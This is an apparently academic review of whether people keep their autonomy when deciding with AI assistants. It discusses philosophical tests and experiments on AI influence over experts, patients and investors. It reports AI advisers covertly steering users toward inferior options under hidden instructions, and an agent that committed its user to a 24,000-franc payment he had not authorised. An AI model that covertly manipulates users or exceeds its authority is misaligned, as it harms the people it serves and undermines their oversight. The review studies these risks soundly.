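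In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a research mentor said the difference between a project that felt like theirs and one that didn't was "Who's doing the prompting, who's defending the claims". A lawyer claimed ownership of AI-generated messages because they had rewritten all of them. A technology executive felt more ownership of graphic novels they could not have made without AI than of a refund that an AI agent negotiated, which they could easily have handled alone. In that case, depending more on AI did not mean feeling less ownership. But a feeling of ownership is weak evidence of autonomy, because people can have it even when a system has misled them.

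*Answerability*, a book chapter on Westlund's approach, objects that being answerable may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. A patient who can afford only one treatment might explain very well why he took it. The objection seems right, so the answerability test cannot replace Raz's requirement of adequate options.

### Three assistants and one operation

Suppose the patient chooses surgery with each of three assistants, and can cancel at any time before the operation.

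One assistant only informs him, describing surgery and monitoring at equal length without ranking them. He decides he would rather risk incontinence than spend years waiting for test results, and he would have decided the same if the assistant had then argued for either option.

Another AI openly recommends surgery. It cites the patient's good general health and his fear of waiting, and explains how it weighed them. This convinces him, but an equally good case for monitoring would have convinced him too.

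A third AI favours surgery, without saying so, because the hospital earns more from operations. Everything it tells the patient is true, but it spends three paragraphs on survival and only provides a link about incontinence. He thinks he has read a neutral summary, but he would have chosen monitoring if the emphasis had been reversed.

| Test | Informs | Recommends | Quietly favours surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
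| Control | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless control requires knowing the reasons to refuse |
| Endorsement | Passes | Passes | Probably fails |
| Counterfactual | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Answerability | Passes | Depends on whether he makes the reasons his own | May pass |

The control test, in its ordinary form, doesn't distinguish the three assistants. The counterfactual test treats an open recommendation and a hidden slant alike, which seems too harsh on the open recommendation. Only the endorsement test clearly separates the open recommendation from the hidden slant, because the patient who received the recommendation already knew how the assistant influenced him.

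Surprisingly, the patient with the slanted assistant may pass the answerability test. He has true reasons for surgery, understands them, and would listen if his wife objected. Westlund holds that outside influences on a person's commitments are "domesticated" when the person is answerable for those commitments, because the commitments are then open to review. She accepts that this applies even if nobody ever challenges the person. Her view is plausible for values someone grew up with and has decades to reconsider, but less so for an operation next Tuesday, when the only facts the patient could use to review his decision came from the assistant that slanted it.

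*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls this kind of pressure "stealth influence" and argues that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. It recommends asking whether the person had genuine alternatives, whether their reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed. The patient had alternatives and could have disagreed, so the remaining question is whether his reasons were his own. They were his own in that he cared about them, but the hospital had chosen which ones he would notice.

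Even the endorsement test needs care, because the patient may learn about the hospital's motive, resent the assistant, and still want the operation. He would then have made a new decision with better information, which could be his own even if the old one was not. Regret is also ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs in real conversations that AI had distorted people's actions, and it counted regret only when it was attributable to the AI's influence. It treated users who had weighed the AI's input against their own judgment as acting autonomously, however badly things turned out. If the patient becomes incontinent and wishes he had waited, that alone doesn't show that the choice wasn't his.

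### When both options are equally defensible

Suppose the patient has no assistant. The urologist on duty on Monday leans towards surgery, and the one on Tuesday leans towards monitoring. Both give good reasons, and he would have followed either one's advice. He fails the counterfactual test, as he did with the assistant that recommended surgery, but most people would say that he made his own decision.

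An adviser's leaning can change the answer without any obvious error. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data to answer the same question. In politics, public health, psychology and biology, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions that matched their assigned beliefs. A majority of independent human experts still approved 78% of the reports. In an earlier study, 42 human teams analysed one immigration dataset, and their estimates also differed with their ideology. The agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies.

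People who think the patient remains free can answer that something has to break a tie. If he tossed a coin, the coin would settle the matter, and nobody would say that it had taken away his freedom. The claim that any cause outside a person's control undermines their autonomy gives no special reason to worry about AI, because it would count against the urologist and the patient's upbringing as much as against the assistant. The same is true of the view held by incompatibilists, philosophers who think that a choice fully determined by such causes is not self-governed.

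A critic can accept the comparison and say that the patient governs himself poorly in both cases. As Laitinen and Sahlgren note, Kant regarded an arbitrary choice made without considered reasons as a failure of autonomy. We may tolerate the duty roster's influence only because we could never practically remove it. This reply is consistent, but few real decisions meet its standard.

A better reply is that the options may be equally defensible for patients in general but not for him. He drives a bus and can't stop whenever he likes, which counts against surgery. He also sleeps badly before every test, which counts against monitoring. If he thought about how much each of these matters to him, he might find that one option was better for him. If he simply follows the adviser, he may skip this weighing, the one part of the decision that nobody else could do for him. A good urologist or AI assistant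 would ask him about his work and his sleep.

The critic can also point out that nobody arranged the duty roster to influence the patient, whereas a company may have chosen its assistant's leaning for a reason. This difference is real, but it lies in the purpose behind the influence rather than in the use of AI. A hospital would also be influencing patients on purpose if it put surgeons on duty whenever a profitable patient was due.

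The counterfactual test has other weaknesses. If surgery really is much better for a patient, an equally persuasive case for monitoring would have to mislead him, and the fact that he could be misled does not show that he was wrong to follow the honest case. A man who would choose surgery whatever anyone told him also passes the test. Westlund discusses a fictional character, Bigsby, who is so sure of his values that he cannot imagine being mistaken, and concludes that he is controlled by them rather than governing himself.

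So a failed counterfactual test is better treated as a warning than as proof that the decision was not the patient's own. It shows that the adviser's leaning settled the choice, and it then matters whether the patient knew that and was content with it. An assistant could help by showing how close the decision was. Miao and colleagues propose Agentic Bootstrap, a method in which AI agents sample and record many plausible ways of analysing the same data. If the patient learned that 52 of 100 such analyses favoured surgery, he would know that the recommendation could easily have gone the other way. He could then think harder about what he wants, or knowingly let the assistant decide.

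### Whether a person and an AI system can decide together

So far, a "joint decision" has meant only that a person and an AI system both contribute to it. A couple who decide to have a child do more than contribute, and the philosopher Michael Bratman has spent decades trying to explain what more is involved. Bratman (2008) considers a simple idea from game theory that may not be enough, which is that each person pursues what they value in light of what the other is doing, and that all this is out in the open. Two strangers who step around each other on a pavement may fit that description without doing anything together.

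As Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, summarises Bratman's fuller account, two people act jointly if:

- each intends that they do it together, and not merely that each does their own part;
- each one's plan for reaching the goal relies on the other's contribution;
- each adjusts to what the other does;
- each stays committed for as long as the other does;
- both know all of this about each other, and know that the other knows it.

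The patient and his wife could meet these conditions while working out how to live with his illness. An AI assistant would behave as if it met several of them, by adjusting to his replies, breaking his goal into steps that depend on him, and keeping track of the plan over many conversations. But Yao holds that current AI systems do not form shared intentions or make real commitments, and calls the result a "functional illusion" of cooperation. The danger is that people mistake it for real cooperation, and so trust the assistant more and check it less.

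*From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) similarly argues that an AI system can be a very effective functional collaborator but not an authentic one, because it cannot share goals and beliefs with a person as another conscious being can.

Chai and Railton make the contrast less sharp. They treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees:

- representing the environment and the available actions;
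- having goals;
- forming expectations about the value of each action;
- selecting actions;
- planning and monitoring oneself;
- learning when things turn out differently than expected;
- doing all this without outside control, which is AI independence.

Agency comes in degrees. A sponge larva has a little, since it can swim towards light and pick a place to settle on a reef. Humans have much more, and can plan together and regulate themselves by norms. Chai and Railton want AI systems to work as "genuine collaborators on joint tasks", with some critical perspective of their own. On this approach, an assistant could be good at planning with someone but poor at keeping commitments.

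That describes today's assistants better than a simple yes or no. But greater capability would not automatically make them committed. If the patient's wife lost interest halfway through his treatment, she would let him down. If a company retires the assistant, the company may have let him down, but it is hard to see how the assistant has.

The patient also probably should not want a full partner in this decision. Someone who intends that "we" choose surgery intends something about what happens to the patient's body. His wife may reason with him for weeks, but she has no authority over the decision unless he gives it to her. In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that people can share authority over their choices by exercising their own powers to do so, which means the patient decides whether to share his. The best arrangement may therefore be for the patient and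 the assistant to deliberate together and for the patient alone to decide, which does not require the assistant to intend anything.

Deciding together with an AI assistant requires a patient to contribute to the decision. Westlund's dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), argues that extreme deference damages joint deliberation as well as individual autonomy. If the patient adopts every suggestion, only the assistant is contributing, however capable it is.

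### Who answers for the result

Parks distinguishes "shared autonomy" from shared intention. A human-AI team has shared autonomy only if it combines the machine's abilities with an attentive human and some way for affected people to get an answer. His example of failure is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors picked her up six seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. Its designers had suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver was not paying enough attention. Engineers, operators and regulators had each handled part of the system, and none was in a position to notice her and respond.

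To detect when AI is replacing human care, Parks suggests imagining the team without the AI. It is supporting people if they could still care for one another, only more slowly or less precisely, and starting to replace them if they couldn't. The patient's assistant passes this test if he and his urologist could still talk the decision through, with more effort. But the test gives the wrong result for a deaf patient who relies on AI to turn his doctor's speech into text. The conversation might be impossible without the AI, even though it hasn't replaced anyone. Parks's other requirement, a person or institution that can explain, apologise and make amends, seems more reliable.

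According to Yao, California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by saying that it acted autonomously. The law does not settle how to divide the blame. In March 2026, the New York Times reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to commit him to that payment, so Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from the plan.

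The patient's position is closer to that of the American lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In both cases, the AI system proposes and the human carries out the proposal. The court blamed the lawyers for abandoning their role as gatekeepers, which was fair because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. It would be much less fair to blame a patient for not checking a summary of the medical literature. His choice of treatment can still be his own, but whoever supplied or approved the assistant is responsible for errors in the facts it gave him.

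Such errors are hard to trace because people easily credit the AI system with decisions that several parties made. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One user had scheduled her companion to wake up, and it then researched a school she had once mentioned. She described the waking as programmed, but the research as "something he decided at that moment". But developers had written the prompts and defaults, she had configured the companion, and the model had supplied what they left unspecified. The paper recommends showing users which behaviours the software enforces, which it only instructs the model to follow, and which are defaults. The patient could then see whether the preference for surgery came from his own settings, the hospital's or the model.

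AI systems might eventually be held responsible for some results. Chai and Railton think that responsibility lies with the producer or the user for now, but they ask what should happen if a self-driving car causes an accident even though it met every safety standard and its human "co-pilot" was careful. They compare AI agents to corporations, which courts can fine or break up even though they have no single mind. Authorities could similarly restrict an AI agent's resources or freedom of action, and the agent could learn from the penalty. Laitinen and Sahlgren also hold people responsible for today's systems. They think that there are norms for how AI systems ought to be, but that only the people who design and use them have duties.

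The comparison with corporations shows that an agent can be accountable without having feelings. But a fined corporation has money to compensate its victims, and people who can be made to explain themselves. Limiting an assistant's access to hospital records might prevent the next mistake, but it would not help the man who had the wrong operation. Until AI systems can make amends, somebody else has to take responsibility for their mistakes.

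A decision may also be a person's own partly because they take responsibility for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, taking responsibility requires people to see themselves as agents and accept that others may fairly react to what they do, for instance with blame. The patient can take responsibility for his choice in this way, but not for a slant he never knew about.

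### What evidence would bear on each view

People who think a patient stays free by making the final decision rely mainly on the control test. The relevant evidence is whether people reject bad advice when they can, and what they lose by doing so. If almost nobody rejects advice that is plainly wrong, the power to refuse does little to protect them.

The view that AI can make people freer depends on people endorsing the decisions they make with it and being answerable for them. Researchers could tell people afterwards how a system had shaped their decision and ask whether they still stood by it. This would be most informative if people also had a real chance to change the decision, since they may defend a choice because they can no longer undo it.

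Critics who worry about hidden influence rely on the counterfactual test, which suits experiments best. A randomised trial, such as the one Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin ran with analysts, can show how much AI advice shifts people's judgments. If an assistant argued for surgery to one random group and equally well for monitoring to another, and 70% of the first group and 40% of the second chose surgery, then roughly 30% or more of such people would follow the assistant in either direction. The trial could not identify which patients these were, so it would not show whether any particular patient's choice was his own.

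None of the four tests can detect domination or gradual disempowerment, because each applies to one decision at a time. Examining a patient's choice won't reveal that a company has unused power over the assistant, or that urologists are slowly disappearing. Evidence of these has to come from contracts, markets and institutions.

Answerability is the hardest to measure, because a patient's fluent explanation may have come from the assistant. A researcher could take the assistant away and raise an objection it had never mentioned, such as what incontinence would mean for a man who drives a bus. It would be enough for the patient to recognize that the objection was his to deal with and be willing to reconsider the decision because of it, even if he had no good answer.

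## What experiments show about people who take AI advice

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial in which Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin applied the counterfactual test to professional analysts. People usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains. The trial is probably the best test of that assumption so far.

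### A trial that set the AI's opinion by coin flip

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They were working for an invented farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service, and had to recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The board wanted the service to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) lists the four choices this left to each analyst:

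- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to look at how farms changed after joining, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on farms that had joined or on all members;
- whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight.

Both options were defensible each time, but each choice could shift the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

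The analysts did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to a German account, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, they would have matched the coin about half the time. About 86% of analysts chose option A when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent favoured B, so the effect of the agent's preference was 72 percentage points.

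This also gives a rough idea of how many decisions depended on the coin. Suppose 72 of every 100 decisions would have followed the agent in either direction, and the analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless. About half of those 28 would match the agent by chance, bringing the total to about 86 matches. If some analysts would have opposed the agent whatever it favoured, the share of followers must have been higher than 72%, but no more than 86%. So at least seven in ten of these decisions failed the counterfactual test.

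A coin flip also set the agent's leaning on the final recommendation. This leaning had an effect of only about 17 points (p = 0.069). If the leaning had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. With 50 analysts, the researchers could not distinguish a moderate effect from none.

The analysts did not have full control over their recommendation, because the agent had already influenced the estimate they based it on. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The prostate patient could be in the same position if his assistant decides which studies count and how to measure quality of life, and then leaves him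 to draw his own conclusion.

### How the analysts explained their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected a coin toss.

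The 15% figure doesn't show that the analysts were "apparently completely unconsciously" presenting Claude's analysis as their own, as Wright concludes. An analyst who is asked why she counted every farm equally will naturally give a reason for doing so, and may see no need to add who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. But a manager who read these justifications could not have told how much of the judgment came from the agent.

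People also fail to acknowledge influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated prices in property listings as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment. The coin-flip trial did not include a human colleague who argued equally well for a random option, so nobody knows whether such a colleague would have influenced people less than Claude did.

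In 77% of the decisions, Claude stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of these analysts probably had no opinion for Claude to override. But analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed, compared with 7% when it agreed, so they rarely changed sides on their own.

People should sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument, and doing so is different from deferring. But in every case there was also a good argument for the other side, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might accept it, though the analysts could have asked.

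### Limits of the trial, and what the agent improved

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. The researchers also told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary assistant might do so less firmly.

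The agent also favored one side when the researchers did not assign it one, picking the same five options in 91% of runs. In everyday use, analysts who follow the agent would therefore mostly end up on the same side, whereas in the trial they split evenly. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation. There is some evidence that agreement among AI systems also influences people. Lee (2026) had 127 people face several AI agents at once. They changed their opinions faster and became more confident when most of the agents agreed, while a dissenting agent slowed this down and led people to deliberate more.

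According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect on the analysts, although a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. Expertise seems to have helped more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often chose to finish less and check the agent's work. The two results are compatible, because an expert can spot an invalid solution, but there was no error to spot in the analysts' coin-flip trial.

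The agent also seems to have improved the analysts' work. Eleven other analysts chose to do the task without AI, and IT之家 reports that 55% of their analyses (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% (about three of 50) of those done with the agent. The analysts without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The size of the benefit is uncertain because these numbers are small and the analysts without AI had selected themselves. But an analyst who refused the agent's help to protect her independence might have made more mistakes as a result.

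### People who stop saying "I don't know"

A person who isn't sure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI system offers them an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

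In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stored AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In later experiments, people who had AI and no money at stake got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. One experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

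Three of the experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer. In the version where participants saw a reminder of this before every question, the payments raised the share of questions they declined from 32% to 41% without AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. They also consulted the AI less often, about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right.

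Incentives helped, but not much. With AI and money at stake, people got 16% of the questions right, declined to answer 8%, and got 76% wrong. On average they lost about 36 cents over the six questions, though they could have lost nothing by saying "I don't know" each time. People without AI lost about 3 cents. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people with no money at stake declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to ask for advice.

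Relying on the AI may have been sensible, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot have been, because the AI was usually wrong. The participants did not know that somebody had picked the questions to defeat the model, and people whose assistants are right about most things have some reason to trust them about a film. More advanced models were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments are better evidence of whether people notice when they should stop trusting AI than of whether they trust it too much in general. Few noticed, and some must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own, since people without AI were right three times as often.

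The prostate patient can also decline to answer, by saying that he isn't ready to choose. If a fluent answer makes him feel that he knows enough, he may decide without taking the month he needed to think, even though nobody has hurried him. A film quiz is only weak evidence that this would happen, because a wrong answer about a turtle's colour costs at most 10 cents.

### Advisers with hidden aims

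In both of these studies, researchers made the AI biased or wrong to measure its influence, and its advice wasn't meant to benefit anyone. Other experiments imitate an adviser that serves someone other than the user. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people consider everyday decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medication or dealing with a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). People rated the options before and after consulting one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and one had both that instruction and a set of established influence tactics.

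The advisers with hidden aims raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option roughly five to eight times. The shift reached 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 points in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, not far below the neutral adviser's ratings. So a hospital could learn very little from a patient's satisfaction with his assistant about whether it had served him well.

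The participants only rated options and did not face the consequences of choosing them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* first described the trial in 2025, so the AI systems are fairly old. Newer models might be better at steering people, or less likely to do it.

Knowing whose interests an adviser serves may not protect people from bad advice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference.

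This result counts against the view that hidden influence is the main danger. A bank that discloses its interest may no longer be manipulating its customers in Susser and colleagues' sense, but it influences them just as much. People may know that an adviser is biased without knowing how far to correct for it. People choosing between two funds could at least have compared the payouts, but a patient who learns that his hospital earns more from surgery has no such easy comparison.

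AI can also influence people without advising them. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes two experiments, one with 1,097 participants, in which people wrote about contested issues while a program suggested how to continue their sentences. Their attitudes shifted. The shift remained when the researchers included people who had not accepted the suggestions, which suggests that seeing them can be enough. Writing alongside the program also seems to have influenced people more than just reading the text. If the patient drafts a message to his urologist with this kind of help, the suggestions may slightly change his view of what he wants to ask.

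### Advice that left donations unchanged

Some experiments find no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed this in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some got no advice. On average, people said they would give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant.

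People disregarded the AI even though they rated it as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. By contrast, in investment experiments at City St George's, University of London, also published in November 2026, people preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them just as much. How much people like an adviser seems to be a poor guide to how closely they follow the advice.

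The AI adapted to the participants, which gave them little reason to change their plans and explains part of the null result. When Maier and colleagues asked the model how to divide the money outside these conversations, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers.

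The result is also weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears. People who talked to the AI gave £4.60 less than people who talked to nobody, and with a sample of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about £10 less to £1 more. A Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, favoured "no effect" over an effect by only 2.4 to 1 in this comparison. It was 5.2 to 1 in the comparison between AI and human advice, which is stronger but still moderate evidence. In that comparison, only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the donation results were the same among those who did.

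A bigger difference from the coin-flip trial is that nobody told ChatGPT to favour large or small donations. If it encouraged generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less, it could have changed many decisions without changing the average. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because the preferences people stated before the chat strongly predicted their final decisions, though a handful changed the amount by more than £50 after talking to one kind of adviser or the other. The experiment suggests that a chatbot mostly doesn't change people's decisions when it hasn't been told to favour an outcome, but it can't show what effect a chatbot would have if it had been.

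### Signs of lost judgment in real conversations

Experiments cannot show how often people give up their judgment in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* reports Anthropic's analysis, published in January 2026, of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and the researchers checked these ratings against human ones. A conversation counted as severe if the AI's role was so extensive that it fundamentally compromised the user's judgment.

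Severe disempowerment potential was rare, at about 770 per million conversations for beliefs, 480 for value judgments and 170 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three. The rate of disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was close to zero for software development, about 5.6% for health and about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle. On every topic, fewer than 1% of conversations contained evidence that people had acted on the AI's influence.

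The topics with the highest rates are also ones where people make many vital decisions. People typically asked Claude what they should do or had it write a message to a partner or relative, then accepted the answer with little resistance and without Claude pushing them. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgment. A person in a crisis who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband may not be delegating in any considered way, though defenders of free delegation could say that freedom allows people to cede their judgment. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in roughly 1 in 300 conversations, and the potential for distortion was greater when people were more vulnerable.

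Users' ratings show how hard the endorsement test is to apply. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. When they appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgments or sent a message it had written, the ratings fell below average, and some wrote things like "it wasn't me". So approval given before acting may not last. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably, and nobody can expect them to withdraw that approval while they still hold those beliefs.

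The study measured potential rather than confirmed harm, because the researchers saw only the conversations and not what happened afterwards. Anthropic did the research, which covered only its own consumer product. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not say whether this reflected a change in the users, in what they chose to rate, or in how people use AI.

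### Why the effects differ so much

| Experiment | Was there a right answer? | Did the AI favour one option? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | No, both options were defensible | Yes, at random | 72 points on analytical choices |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Yes | Yes, almost always a wrong answer | Right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% without payment |
| Sabour, Liu and colleagues | Yes, by design | Yes, covertly | Up to 38 points on money, 20 on emotional matters |
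| The two index funds | Yes | Yes, the worse fund | Right choices fell from 64% to 34% |
| Maier and colleagues | No, it depended on the person's values | No | No significant difference in donations |

The table doesn't establish that AI influences people on facts and technical questions but not on values. The only experiment about values is also the only one in which the AI had no side to take, so either difference could explain the result. A trial that randomly assigned ChatGPT to favour large or small donations would separate the two explanations.

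Independent research gives some support for a difference between facts and values. In an experiment described in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023), people conformed more to an AI system when they counted things, and more to a human when they interpreted images. The smaller shift in the emotional decisions studied by Sabour, Liu and colleagues also suggests such a difference. But this may have less to do with values as such than with how settled people's views are. Most people have long had an idea of how to treat a friend or how much to give to charity, while hardly any of the analysts can have had an opinion about how to weight farms in a cooperative they had just read about.

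In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) similarly expects an AI's bias to have less influence if it conflicts with people's own biases or if the task matters more to them than the coin-flip task, which she describes as fairly low in stakes and neutral in values. This is a hypothesis, but the film quiz fits it, since people with money at stake consulted the AI less and overrode it more often. The sums were tiny, and the effect of larger ones is unknown.

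*Tailored to you* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications. This is reassuring about crude persuasion, but less so about a capable assistant, which can produce a good justification for either of two defensible treatments.

### Influence that helps people

Even a very large effect of AI advice on people's decisions does not show that they lost their autonomy. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth management platform that had introduced an AI assistant. She linked their questions and the AI's answers to their trades, and compared investors who had started using the assistant with those who had not yet started. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The return that people gave up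 by failing to diversify fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified.

Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. If the effect is real, the assistant changed what people did with their own money, much as the chatbot that promoted the worse fund did. But nearly all investors want a better return for the same risk, and the assistant helped them pursue that goal, while the other chatbot made it harder to reach.

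However, the good outcome doesn't prove that these investors governed themselves. It would help to know whether they could explain why they had diversified, and whether they would stand by that choice after a year in which a single stock beat their portfolio, but trading records cannot show this.

The 86% figure from the coin-flip trial has a similar limit, because it does not separate analysts who weighed the agent's argument and accepted it from any who simply let its choice stand.

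### How far this reaches decisions about treatment or family

Participants in these experiments judged films, funds, farms and donations. None made a vital decision, and most could forget the result the next day. The closest evidence on serious decisions is a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you*, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the study's title, the advice "does not improve their well-being". These are self-reports, and the AI may have advised some people to do what they were going to do anyway.

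AI advice may have less influence on a man with a prostate tumour. He has weeks to decide, will talk to his wife and a urologist, and cares far more about the result than an analyst cares about an invented cooperative. He may also have firm views about some of the consequences, such as whether he could bear to give up driving a bus.

In other respects he resembles the analysts, but he is in a weaker position. Both options are defensible, and the assistant will probably describe them before he has formed an opinion. He is new to the subject, whereas the analysts had at least passed a test on the methods they were choosing between. He is also frightened, and in the Claude conversations vulnerability was associated with greater potential for distortion.

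The evidence therefore gives most reason to worry about the parts of his decision on which he has no settled view, such as which risks to compare and how to read the survival figures. There is less reason to think that an assistant could talk him out of something he has cared about for years. This is an extrapolation, and it would be hard to test, because no ethics committee should let researchers randomly choose which cancer treatment an assistant will promote. With the patients' consent and a doctor's review afterwards, researchers could randomly vary which of two equally accepted treatments an assistant describes first, and measure how much the order affects patients' choices.

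## Whether oversight and better design protect human judgment

The prostate patient does not have to rely on his assistant alone, because a urologist will see him before any operation and can correct what it told him. The frameworks depend heavily on professionals like her. Article 14 of the AI Act, for example, requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. That protects the patient only if professionals notice an AI system's errors and keep the skill to notice them.

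### Professionals who can overrule an AI system

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on doctors who use AI. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

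| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All these radiologists were free to ignore the suggestions. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect in hospitals is unknown, because the study's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

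An AI system can also mislead a doctor by flagging nothing. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% on their own but only 39% with the AI. They may have searched less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

The same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. This supports the view that AI influence resembles other influence, but it is a problem for laws that rely on the overseer to resist it.

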